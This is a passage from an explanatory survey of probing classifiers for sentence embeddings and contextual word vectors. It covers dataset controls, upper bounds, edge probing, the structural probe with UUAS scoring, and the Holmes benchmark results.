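In semantic odd man out, a random replacement could create pairs of words that hardly ever occur together. A probe could then detect the replacement from the odd pair alone, without using the rest of the sentence. To replace a word *o* between the words *a* and *b*, Conneau and colleagues therefore chose a word *r* so that the pairs *a r* and *r b* are about as frequent in the corpus as *a o* and *o b*. They compared frequencies on a logarithmic scale, so 20 occurrences are as close to 40 as 2,000 are to 4,000.

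They tested this control with a simple classifier that uses only words and adjacent word pairs. It scored 39.9%, which they take to confirm that superficial pairs don't reveal the intruder. But a classifier with no clues should score about 50%, and the gap is too large to be chance on 10,000 sentences. The separation of intruders between the sets probably explains it. A word that was an intruder in training is never one in the test, so a classifier that has learned to associate it with "modified" will tend to be wrong when it appears. On bigram shift, which has no frequency matching, the same classifier scored 63.8%, because swapped words often form unlikely pairs.

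Conneau and colleagues balanced the coordination inversion sentences for clause length. If the second clause were usually longer in ordinary prose, for example, a probe could use a long first clause as a sign of inversion and ignore the meaning. For this task and semantic odd man out, they also never included both the original and altered versions of a sentence, so no test sentence is another version of a training sentence.

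The last control is to give the probe only one sentence embedding as input. Conneau and colleagues write that extra inputs, such as the word vectors in two of the tasks of Adi and colleagues, pollute the evaluation of the sentence embedding. Their version of word content uses the 1,000 words as the possible answers, so the probe doesn't need a word vector to specify which word is being tested. This makes the task narrower, since it includes no very common or very rare words.

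### One item, from book to dataset

The subject number example comes from Conneau and colleagues' presentation slides. The steps below follow their description, with the parser's analysis filled in by hand.

1. **Select a sentence.** "The hobbits waited patiently." has four words and a full stop. It just meets the minimum length of five if punctuation counts, as it does in the 22-token example above.
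2. **Parse it.** The parser tags *the* as a determiner, *hobbits* as a plural noun (NNS), *waited* as a past-tense verb (VBD) and *patiently* as an adverb. It groups *the hobbits* into a noun phrase and *waited patiently* into a verb phrase.
3. **Find the main subject.** The main verb is *waited*, and its subject is the phrase *the hobbits*, whose central noun is *hobbits*. This step is harder in "The anger in his voice surprised even himself", where *voice* is nearer to the verb but *anger* is the noun that counts.
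4. **Read the tag.** NNS means plural, so the label is "plural". A singular common noun would have the tag NN.
5. **Balance the classes.** The training set needs 50,000 sentences with each label, and the test set 5,000.
6. **Assign the noun to one set.** If this sentence goes into the test set, so does every other selected sentence with *hobbits* as its main subject. The rule applies to word forms, so the singular *hobbit* could still be the subject of a training sentence.

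The finished item consists of the sentence and its label. In this sentence, only *hobbits* shows the number of the subject, since *waited* has the same form in the singular and plural.

The only labels in the released data are NN and NNS. The parser gives pronouns and names other tags, so sentences with those as subjects seem to be missing. A score on this task therefore covers only common nouns and could be a poor guide to how an encoder represents *they* or *she*.

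### The human upper bounds

Conneau and colleagues also estimated how high scores could reasonably get. They call these estimates human-validated upper bounds, but only one of their three methods measures how well people do the task.

| Task | Most common label | Upper bound | Source of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100 | assumption |
| Word content | 0.5 | 100 | assumption |
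| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 98.0 | crowd workers |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 84.0 | check of the parser |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 84.0 | check of the parser |
| Tense | 50.0 | 85.0 | check of the parser |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 88.0 | check of the parser |
| Object number | 50.0 | 86.5 | check of the parser |
| Semantic odd man out | 50.0 | 81.2 | crowd workers |
| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 85.0 | crowd workers |

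Human accuracy on the surface tasks was assumed to be 100%, since anyone patient enough could count a sentence's words or find the one that is on the list.

For the five tasks with labels from the parser, an author with linguistic training checked 200 random test sentences per task. The upper bound is the proportion that the parser had analysed correctly, which was 85% for tense. If the parser's errors were random, a probe that always found the true tense would disagree with the label in the other 15% of sentences and score 85%.

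Yet plain averages of word vectors scored 89.1% on tense, above the supposed limit. Sample size may partly explain this. With 200 sentences, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the parser's true accuracy could be close to 90%. The parser's errors may also follow patterns that a probe can learn from 100,000 examples. Conneau and colleagues trained an encoder to reproduce this parser's trees, and it exceeded the limit on most of these tasks, which they attribute to learned parser errors. The figures are therefore estimates of label quality that a probe can exceed.

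For the three tasks with altered sentences, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 1,000 random test sentences were acceptable. The main reason to expect accuracy below 100% is that an alteration can produce a good sentence by accident. One altered sentence reads "He pulled out the large round onion and saw the amber balm inside". The original had *cork* instead of *onion* and is arguably no more plausible.

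Conneau and colleagues collected at least ten judgements per sentence and used a control set to filter out careless workers. The control set contained the sentences on which two authors had agreed after independently annotating 200 per task. The researchers kept judgements only from workers who had rated at least ten control sentences with at least 90% accuracy. This left an average of 12 judgements per sentence for bigram shift, but 2.9 for coordination inversion and 2.5 for semantic odd man out. The upper bounds are based on majority votes, which can't correct many individual mistakes when there are only two or three voters. A probe could also beat the workers on semantic odd man out just by detecting statistical traces that people don't notice, if replacing words leaves any.

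Researchers still make datasets by damaging natural sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The paper acknowledges that some of the originals may be ungrammatical, that a change may make a sentence implausible without breaking its grammar, and that real mistakes are rarely this simple. A probe that does well on such data may have learned to recognise these particular changes rather than ungrammaticality in general.

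### Sentences made to order

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) argues against relying on natural text because grammatically difficult sentences are rare in a corpus, finding them requires clean parses, and confounds are hard to control. The tasks of Conneau and colleagues illustrate the last two problems. They contain parser errors, and a word-based classifier scored 68.9% on subject number even though none of the target nouns in the test had been targets in training.

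When researchers generate the sentences, they decide in advance what varies. In their 2016 proposal, Ettinger and colleagues gave the example of classifying sentences by whether the professor is the agent of *recommend*, meaning the one who recommends. The answer is yes for "the school hired the researcher that the professor recommended" and no for "the school hired the professor that the researcher recommended". Both sentences contain the same words, so the words alone don't determine the label. Neighbouring words can also be misleading. "The professor that liked the school recommended the researcher" contains the sequence *the school recommended*, although the professor did the recommending.

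*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that generates thousands of such sentences. It starts from a description of an event that specifies the verb, who does what to whom, the tense, whether the sentence is active or passive, and whether it is negated. A participant can also have a relative clause. The researcher fixes some of these details, and the program fills in the rest from its vocabulary. A set of rules then converts the description into one particular sentence. For a helping event with a professor as the helper, a sleeping student as the one helped, passive voice and negation, the result is "The student who is sleeping was not helped by the professor". The labels come from the description, so they contain no parser errors.

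To keep the sentences plausible, Ettinger and colleagues used only nouns for people and verbs that can take any of those nouns as subject or object, such as "recommend" with "lawyer" and "student". They also used fairly common words, allowed at most one relative clause per sentence, and checked large samples by hand.

They built two main tasks:

- **Semantic role.** The probe gets a sentence embedding, a noun and a verb, and decides whether the noun is the agent of the verb. For "the professor helped the student", *professor* and *help* give "yes".
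- **Negation.** The probe gets a sentence embedding and a verb, and decides whether the sentence negates that verb. Each sentence has one negation and two verbs, as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", where *help* is negated and *sleep* is not.

Adverbs such as *actually* separate the negation from its verb so that the probe can't succeed by checking whether *not* comes immediately before the verb in question.

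Both tasks break Conneau and colleagues' rule that a probe should get only a sentence embedding. Ettinger and colleagues identified the extra words by one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1 in the position assigned to the word. These vectors contain no information about a word's meaning or usual position. The probe therefore has to learn from examples how each word is represented in the sentence embeddings, which is why the questions involve only 14 nouns and verbs, in various inflected forms. To test whether the extra inputs revealed the answers, the researchers replaced either the sentence vectors or the word vectors with random ones, and accuracy fell to chance in every task.

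They also made the test sentences differ from the training sentences to block memorisation. In the semantic role task, some noun–verb combinations occurred only in the test set. In the negation task, the test set used adverbs that did not appear in training. As a final check, they ran averaged word vectors through every task. If the averaged vectors do better than chance on a task that requires word order, the sentences must contain a cue in the choice of words, and the researcher can revise them.

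The probe, a network with one hidden layer, was trained on 4,000 items and tested on 1,000. Ettinger and colleagues also included a word-order task, which asks whether a given noun comes before a given verb. Chance accuracy is about 50% on every task.

| Embedding | Word order | Semantic role | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Auto-encoder trained on noisy input | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
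| Skip-thought, reading forwards | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-thought, reading in both directions | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

Generated sentences helped bring the accuracy of averaged word vectors on word order closer to the 50% expected by chance. The averages reached 70% on the Wikipedia sentences of Adi and colleagues, but only 55.0% on the generated ones. Ettinger and colleagues think the remaining 5 points above chance come from a slight bias, because every question pairs a noun with a verb.

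The semantic role scores are low, given how well these encoders record word order. InferSent scores at chance, even though it was trained on entailment, which ought to depend on who did what to whom. The dataset mixes active sentences, passives and relative clauses, so knowing which word came first isn't enough to identify the agent.

The negation scores are much better, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect that an encoder can get the right answer in these sentences by linking the negation to the next verb, regardless of the words between them. The adverbs prevent a solution based on adjacent words, but not this shortcut. The shortcut would also explain why skip-thought does worse when it reads in both directions, since the backward half reads the verb before the negation. Another possible reason is that each half has only 1,200 dimensions, compared with 2,400 for the forward version. Generating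 the sentences therefore didn't fully isolate the understanding of negation, but it made the remaining shortcut easier to identify.

Generated sentences cover little of the language. A typical one is "the doctors that helped the lawyers are being recommended by the student", which is grammatical but unlike most of what people write. Ettinger and colleagues argue that word choice matters little when the question is about structural relations between words, though they accept that it would matter for other properties. In 2016 they had gone further and argued that implausible sentences can be an advantage. People easily understand "blue giraffes interrogate the apple", but its phrases are unlikely to have appeared in an encoder's training data, so the encoder can't rely on having memorised them.

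That is a good argument about what an ideal encoder should be able to do, but generated sentences make low scores harder to interpret. If an encoder trained on books fails on them, it may lack information about semantic roles in general, or it may just handle unfamiliar sentences badly. Common words and simple structures reduce this doubt but do not remove it. Filtered text is closer to what encoders normally process, but a high score on it may come from the redundancy of ordinary prose.

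Researchers now also use language models to write the sentences. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce 250 templates, each a sequence of 6 to 10 part-of-speech tags, and then to write varied sentences that fit them. The researchers checked the output by hand and dropped templates that regularly produced unnatural sentences. This method controls the sequence of tags without restricting the vocabulary to a handful of words.

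*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) describes a dataset of sentence pairs, written by a smaller Gemini model, that are meant to differ in only one property, such as tense, negation or definiteness (*the* or *a*). In another set of pairs, the only change is that a synonym replaces a word. This control depends on how well the model follows its instructions, whereas the program of Ettinger and colleagues follows fixed rules. Language models also left artifacts in NLI data that researchers had them write, so model-written sentences need the same checks with limited baselines as sentences from a corpus.

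## How are words, word pairs and parse trees probed?

Conneau and colleagues' tasks use one vector for a whole sentence, and many questions about language don't fit that format. To test whether a particular noun was the agent of a particular verb, Ettinger and colleagues had to give the probe two extra inputs that identified the words. A sentence vector also doesn't show where in the sentence a piece of information came from. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) points out that an encoder has to merge its word vectors to make a sentence vector, so a probe may infer a property of one word from traces elsewhere in the sentence. In "The hobbits were waiting", for example, a probe could infer from *were* that *hobbits* is plural.

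Models such as BERT make it possible to ask about the words directly, because they compute a separate vector for each one.

### A vector for every word at every layer

Unlike word2vec, a contextual model takes a whole sentence (*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) and returns one vector per word (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ), so a word's vector depends on the words around it. Coenen, Reif and colleagues plotted BERT's vectors for the word *die* in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and found well-separated clusters for three of its meanings (*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, 2019).

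BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector that also encodes its position. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token, using information from the other tokens. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Before probing, a researcher has to choose a layer or combine the vectors from several. The researcher also has to decide how to represent a word that BERT has split, usually by averaging the vectors of its pieces.

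Researchers have built three main kinds of probe on these vectors:

| Design | Input | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word labelling | one word's vector | a label, such as "plural noun" | accuracy or F1 |
| Edge probing | the vectors inside one or two marked stretches of text | labels for the stretch, or for the relation between the two | F1 |
| Structural probe | the vectors of all the words in a sentence | a distance for every pair of words, and from these a tree | UUAS, the share of correct tree edges recovered |

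### Labelling single words

Word labelling uses the same experiment as before, but the probe takes the vector of one word and predicts a label for that word, such as its part of speech. According to John Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Belinkov and colleagues used this design in 2017 to study what translation systems learn about morphology, the grammatical information in word forms. Their probe was a network with one hidden layer.

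Contextual vectors are not subject to the upper bound that Köhn calculated for fixed embeddings, but probing them still requires a baseline, because the part of speech of most words can be predicted without context. Tenney and colleagues' part-of-speech probe scored 96.9 on BERT-large and 88.1 on the vectors that BERT starts from, before any layer has added context.

Word meaning can be probed in the same way, even with a very simple classifier. Coenen and colleagues averaged BERT-base's vectors for each sense of a word in a labelled corpus, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This gave an F1 of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense.

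### Edge probing

Many linguistic facts, such as who pushed whom, concern two words or phrases. A full analysis of a sentence is a graph whose labelled edges connect these units. Tenney and colleagues split the graph into single edges and train a probe to label each one. An item consists of a sentence, one or two spans (unbroken stretches of words) and the correct labels. In one of their examples, the spans are *eat* and *strawberry ice cream*, and the correct label marks the ice cream as the thing acted on.

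The sentence first goes through a frozen encoder. The probe then receives only the vectors inside the spans, here one for *eat* and three for *strawberry ice cream*, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from those vectors. It reduces each vector to 256 numbers and averages the vectors in each span, using learned weights. A small neural network takes the two results and gives each possible label a separate probability, so several labels can be right at once. The score is F1 over all the yes-or-no decisions about labels.

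The probe doesn't have to find the spans, so its scores aren't comparable with those of a parser, which does. What they allow is a comparison between vectors. Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each encoder's context-free starting vectors, and the difference shows how much context adds. These are the results for BERT-large, with a weighted blend of its layers:

| Task | Example | Without context | With context | Gain |
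|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | *brand* is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | *is a global brand* is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | in "Atmosphere is always fun", *Atmosphere* is the subject of *fun* | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Named entities | *Disney* is an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | in "Mary pushed John", *Mary* is the agent | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
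| Coreference | *Disney* and a later *it* are the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | in "Mary pushed John", Mary is aware of the pushing | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | the same kind of question | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Winograd coreference | in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", *they* are the characters | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
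| Relations | in "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the pressure caused the burst | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

The gain from context can be small because the context-free vectors already score high. They score 91.8 on named entities, since names usually refer to the same kind of thing wherever they occur, and context closes more than half of the remaining gap to 100. On the second proto-role dataset, by contrast, the context-free vectors fall 18.4 points short of 100, and context adds only 2.5. The Winograd gain is uncertain, because the margin of error for BERT-large is about 6 points either way and BERT-base gained only 0.6.

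The largest gain is on relations, but most of it requires no knowledge of sentence structure. Tenney and colleagues suspected that a word such as *caused* is often enough to identify the relation. They added an unordered list of the sentence's words to the context-free baseline of ELMo, an LSTM-based model, and this alone produced more than 70% of ELMo's gain over that baseline.

Semantic roles show a clearer pattern. Context adds 18.3 points for core roles, such as agent, which depend closely on syntax, and 10.0 points for other roles, such as purpose or cause. Without context, the two groups score almost the same.

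Tenney and colleagues conclude that context improves embeddings mainly on syntactic tasks and less on semantic ones. The proto-role scores support this, but the scores on coreference, their example of a semantic task, fit less well. ELMo gained only 8.7 points on coreference, but BERT-large gained slightly more on coreference than on dependencies.

They also tested how much of ELMo's advantage comes from nearby words. When the probe could use the context-free vectors of one neighbour on each side, it closed 72% of the gap between the context-free baseline and ELMo, averaged over the tasks. Two neighbours on each side closed 79%. Much of what looks like knowledge of sentence structure is therefore available from a window of five words. But ELMo's vectors do contain some long-distance information. Its score on dependency labels was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them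 than for adjacent words, while the window baselines' scores fell much faster with distance. An ELMo with random weights in its contextual layers also beat the context-free vectors, though training accounted for over 70% of the full model's gain over them.

### From labelled pairs to a whole tree

In edge probing, the researcher supplies pairs of words and the probe labels each pair. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether the vectors also encode which words are paired, and therefore the whole parse tree.

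They used dependency trees, in which every word except one is attached to another word, its head. An article is attached to its noun, for instance, and a subject to its verb. The exception is the root, usually the main verb. In "The dog that chased the cats barks", *barks* is the root and the tree has six edges:

- *dog* is attached to *barks*
- *The* and *chased* are attached to *dog*
- *that* and *cats* are attached to *chased*
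- the second *the* is attached to *cats*

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. *Dog* and *barks* are five positions apart in the sentence but one edge apart in the tree. *Cats* and *barks* are next to each other in the sentence but three edges apart in the tree, because the path between them runs through *chased* and *dog*. The full list of distances determines the tree, except for its arrows and labels, because the pairs at distance 1 are the edges.

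BERT's pretraining data doesn't include parse trees, but Hewitt's blog post explains why the model might still learn something like them. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the words *the store was out of food*, but it is the chef who is out of food and needs ingredients. Linking *was* to *chef* therefore helps a model predict what comes next.

### What the matrix has to do

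The structural probe is a single matrix *B* with *k* rows. It turns each word vector *h* into a shorter vector *Bh*, and its prediction for the tree distance between words *i* and *j* is the squared distance between the results:

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

For the example sentence, this number should be 1 for *dog* and *barks* and 3 for *cats* and *barks*, and it should match the tree distance for the other 19 pairs. In the original vectors, *dog* and *cats* may be close because both are animals, or *cats* and *barks* because they are next to each other. *B* has to shrink differences in meaning and position and keep the ones that reflect the tree. *B* is the same for every sentence, so it can't store the tree of any particular one.

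Coenen and colleagues proved that suitable positions exist for any tree. Put the root at zero, and place every other word one unit from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all the other steps. The example needs six directions, one for each edge:

| Word | Head | Ideal position *Bh* | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| barks | none | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | barks | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
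| The | dog | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| chased | dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| that | chased | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| cats | chased | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| the | cats | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |

*Dog* and *barks* differ in one coordinate, so their squared distance is 1. *Cats* and *barks* differ in three, so theirs is 3. A real *B* only has to reproduce these distances, not the exact coordinates. Edges also don't need their own directions reserved in advance, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and so give approximately the right distances.

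Hewitt and Manning found by experiment that squared distance works better than ordinary distance, but did not settle why. The example shows why ordinary distance can't work exactly. *The*, *chased* and *barks* are each one edge from *dog* and two edges from one another, so *dog* would have to lie halfway between *The* and *barks*, and also halfway between *The* and *chased*. That would put *chased* and *barks* at the same point, although they should be two apart. With squared distance, the three words can lie in perpendicular directions from *dog*, each at distance 1, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two of them is 1 + 1 = 2.

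The sentence also shows why the probe needs contextual vectors. If we ignore capitalization, a method with one vector per word assigns the same vector to both instances of *the*. Their predicted distance is then 0 for every *B*, but they are four edges apart in the tree.

### Training the probe and scoring the tree

Hewitt and Manning trained *B* on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, while the model stayed frozen. Training looks for the *B* that minimises

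Σₛ (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢⱼ | *d*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

where *d* is the true tree distance and |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*. If *B* puts *cats* and *barks* at a squared distance of 1 instead of 3, for example, that pair contributes an error of 2. A sentence with |*s*| words has |*s*|² ordered pairs, so dividing by this number prevents long sentences from dominating.

The predicted distances are rarely whole numbers, so a further step turns them into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes one way to do this, Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between the tree and a word not yet in it. Starting from *barks* with perfect distances, the algorithm adds *dog* first, then *The* and *chased*, and eventually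 recovers all six edges.

The score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of correct edges that appear in the predicted tree. If the probe attached *barks* to *cats* instead of *dog* and got everything else right, it would score 5 out of 6, or 83.3%. Connecting each word to the next one, with no knowledge of grammar, scores 3 out of 6 on this sentence, because *The dog*, *that chased* and *the cats* happen to be true edges. UUAS therefore needs a baseline as much as accuracy does. Hewitt and Manning report these results on the Penn Treebank:

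| Vectors | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8 |
| None: each word connected to the next | 48.9 |
| Averages of ELMo's context-free vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 |
| ELMo's context-free vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained LSTM is the most informative baseline. It has learned nothing about language, yet *B* finds 59.8% of the edges in its output, mostly by connecting neighbouring words, with a few simple exceptions. *B* still gets about one edge in six wrong with BERT-large, but the 22.7-point improvement over the LSTM is the evidence that BERT-large's training produced something like a parse tree.

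UUAS ignores the direction of the edges. To recover it, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length ‖*Bh*‖² matches a word's depth, which is its number of edges from the root (the last column of the table of ideal positions). The head of each edge is the word nearer the root. With layer 16 of BERT-large, this probe identified the root of 90.1% of the test sentences. Neither matrix predicts the type of relation, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the method to predict both type and direction, using the angle between word vectors as well as the distance.

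### How to read a UUAS score

A structural probe tests whether one linear transformation makes squared distances between word vectors match tree distances in every sentence, which is a much narrower claim than "BERT knows syntax". Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network to recover more edges from the same vectors, but they chose a restricted probe so that success would show something specific about how the vectors are arranged. A low score could mean that the model stores syntax in another form. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) found that a simple parser with the same number of parameters scored 11.1 UUAS points higher in English, so even a method this small can recover more syntax from the vectors than the structural probe does.

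Hewitt and Manning varied the number of rows in *B* and found no further improvement beyond 64 or 128, so the tree seems to occupy a small part of a space with 768 or 1,024 dimensions. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues trained structural probes on each layer of 32 models. They found that UUAS usually peaks in the middle layers, but a model's UUAS did not predict how well it handled grammar in a separate test.

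Researchers still use the design with few changes. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the original protocol, with a separate 64-row matrix for each layer, but trains the probes on web text instead of newspapers. Scores from the two kinds of text can't be compared directly, because both the corpus and the annotation scheme differ.

Larger models don't necessarily score higher, even on the same data. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on the Penn Treebank, and BERT-base beat GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, by 3 points. One possible reason is that GPT-J processes text from left to right, so it computes the vector for *dog* without using a later word such as *barks*, whereas BERT can use the whole sentence.

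Vigneaux and colleagues also calculated UUAS separately for each type of dependency, because the average can hide large differences. BERT-base did best on links such as the one between a passive verb and its auxiliary (*was* and *paid* in "was paid"). It did worst on links between a main clause and an adverbial clause, such as *burned* and *forgot* in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The two types are about equally common in the treebank, so frequency doesn't explain the gap. Two other factors predicted much of the variation: scores were lower for relations that typically span many words and for relations whose heads vary widely in meaning. The first result fits the finding in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) that structural probes tend to link words that are close together. Vigneaux and colleagues take the second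 as a sign that BERT's representation of syntax is only partly abstract, because the choice of head word should make no difference to a purely abstract link.

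## What have probing tasks found in embeddings?

Probes can recover grammatical information from most of the encoders researchers have tested. The amount depends on the encoder's design and training task, and downstream scores predict it poorly. Studies of large language models have since found signs of more abstract information, including a general distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

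### Two encoders with opposite strengths

Conneau and colleagues used their ten tasks to compare three sentence encoder designs that all start from the same pretrained word vectors. Two are bidirectional LSTMs, which process the sentence in both directions and compute a vector for each word. BiLSTM-last keeps only the final vector, while BiLSTM-max takes the largest value in each coordinate across all the words. The third, Gated ConvNet, combines neighbouring words through eight layers of small filters and then takes the largest values in the same way as BiLSTM-max.

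They trained each design separately on seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German or Finnish. The others were reproducing the input sentence, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, and NLI. After training, they froze the encoders and ran the probes. These are the results for BiLSTM-max after training on English–German translation and on NLI:

| Probing task | Translation | NLI |
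|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 79.9 | 71.7 |
| Word content | 56.0 | 87.3 |
| Bigram shift | 72.1 | 65.1 |
| Tree depth | 52.3 | 41.6 |
| Top constituents | 82.2 | 70.5 |
| Tense | 90.5 | 86.7 |
| Subject number | 90.9 | 80.7 |
| Object number | 89.5 | 80.3 |
| Semantic odd man out | 73.4 | 62.1 |
| Coordination inversion | 76.2 | 66.8 |

The translation encoder did better than the NLI encoder on every probing task except word content, where it was 31 points behind. Yet the NLI encoder did better on 8 of the 11 downstream tasks. For example, it scored 83.5 against 79.3 on film review sentiment, and 76.6 against 68.7 on sentence similarity. The translation encoder was ahead only on detecting paraphrases, identifying the type of answer a question requires, and telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

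Probes recover much less about grammar from the NLI encoder's embeddings, but much more about which words occurred. NLI training did not add this word information, since the same network with random weights already scored 88.8 on word content. Someone who saw only the downstream scores would probably conclude that the NLI encoder stores more of what matters in a sentence.

Conneau and colleagues suggest that shallow word features may be what helps on the downstream tasks, but their results for BiLSTM-last don't fit this explanation well. There, too, the NLI encoder beat the translation encoder on 8 of 11 downstream tasks, but it scored lower on word content (47.3 against 53.1) and on every other probing task except semantic odd man out. The ten probing tasks did not measure whatever made the NLI encoder's embeddings more useful.

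The encoder trained to write out parse trees is a more extreme case. It had the best scores of the BiLSTM-max encoders on all five tasks whose labels came from the parser, partly because it had learned to reproduce that parser's output. But on sentence similarity it scored 36.1, less than half the NLI encoder's score.

### Same training, different embeddings

An encoder's design can affect its probing results as much as its training does. Three encoders trained on NLI had similar accuracies on that task, at 85.3% for BiLSTM-max, 84.0% for BiLSTM-last and 83.5% for Gated ConvNet. But their probing scores differed in ways that NLI accuracy did not predict. On word content, they scored 87.3, 47.3 and 29.2 respectively. On semantic odd man out, Gated ConvNet was the best of the three, 11 points ahead of BiLSTM-max.

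The target language hardly affected the translation encoders' probing scores. Finnish is much more distant from English than French or German is, but the three BiLSTM-max encoders trained to translate into these languages scored within 2.3 points of one another on every probing task. Conneau and colleagues also probed the translation encoders after each pass through the training data. Most scores levelled off early, although the translations kept improving. The word content score continued to rise, and the sentence length score fell. They interpret this fall as the encoder losing a superficial feature as it learns deeper ones.

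BiLSTM-max trained to reproduce its input scored 99.1 on sentence length but only 17.5 on word content, even though it can't reproduce a sentence without some record of the words. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the embedding stores the words in a form their probe can't easily decode.

### Fifty-nine language models on one benchmark

Later probing studies covered many more models and properties, but rarely the same ones. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes*, reviewed 274 studies and counted 289 different tasks and 161 language models. Only three of those models had been through more than a fifth of the tasks. To make broad comparisons possible, they put together 208 English datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena and ran 59 models on them. They sort the phenomena into five types, which they illustrate with the sentence "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air":

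| Type | Example of a phenomenon | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | agreement between subject and verb | correct (with *were* instead of *was*: wrong) |
| Syntax | part of speech of *cucumber* | singular noun |
| Semantics | semantic role of *into the air* | direction |
| Reasoning | negation | no negation |
| Discourse | place in a tree of rhetorical relations | satellite, a supporting part |

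For each dataset, Waldis and colleagues take vectors from the last layer of the frozen model. Depending on the task, they use the vector of one word or an average over a phrase or sentence. They train a linear probe on these vectors five times with different random seeds. They score the probe with F1 when the labels are categories and with a correlation when they are numbers. They rank the models by mean winning rate, which is how often a model beats the others. This rate depends on which models are compared, and it doesn't show by how much a model wins.

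Probes did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three types. Waldis and colleagues think this is because features such as a word's part of speech depend mostly on neighbouring words, while a rhetorical relation can span distant parts of a text. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in size, number of labels and difficulty, so the raw scores are only a rough guide to what the embeddings contain. Comparisons between models on the same datasets are more reliable, and Waldis and colleagues made three.

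BERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, while GPT-2 and most large language models work from left to right. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, the bidirectional ones had a winning rate of 52% and the left-to-right ones 21%, and the gap was clearest in morphology and syntax. Waldis and colleagues also found that even Llama-2, with 70 billion parameters, did not match BERT's part-of-speech accuracy on the 20 most common words, such as *the*. They attribute this to left-to-right models not seeing the words that follow. When *the* comes first in a sentence, such a model has almost nothing to base its vector on.

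Another possible cause is the choice of layer. The last layer of a left-to-right model is closest to the next-word prediction, so it may contain less information about the current word than earlier layers do. Holmes probes only the last layer, so it can't separate the two explanations.

In the Pythia and T5 model families, larger models generally had higher winning rates. Winning rates for morphology and syntax started low, jumped once Pythia passed about 0.5 billion parameters and T5 about 1 billion, then rose slowly. Those for semantics, reasoning and discourse started higher and improved more steadily. T5, which has a bidirectional component, stayed well ahead of Pythia.

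**Instruction tuning** is further training that teaches a model to follow written requests. In 11 comparisons between a tuned model and its original, the winning rate rose by an average of 10 percentage points for morphology and 5 for syntax. It rose slightly for reasoning, barely changed for discourse and fell by 3 points for semantics. Waldis and colleagues conclude that tuning improves a model's ability to mimic language more than its ability to understand it.

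Results vary so much around the averages that this conclusion is shaky. FLAN-UL2 gained 41 points on morphology, while the smallest Llama-2 chat model lost 8. Overall, six of the tuned models improved and five got worse. Vicuna and Tülu-2 both started from the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, but Vicuna gained 7 points overall while Tülu-2 lost 4. Waldis and colleagues point out that Vicuna was trained on fewer but better instructions. The choice of tuning data may therefore matter more than whether a model was instruction-tuned at all.

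### What 147 studies of syntax add up to

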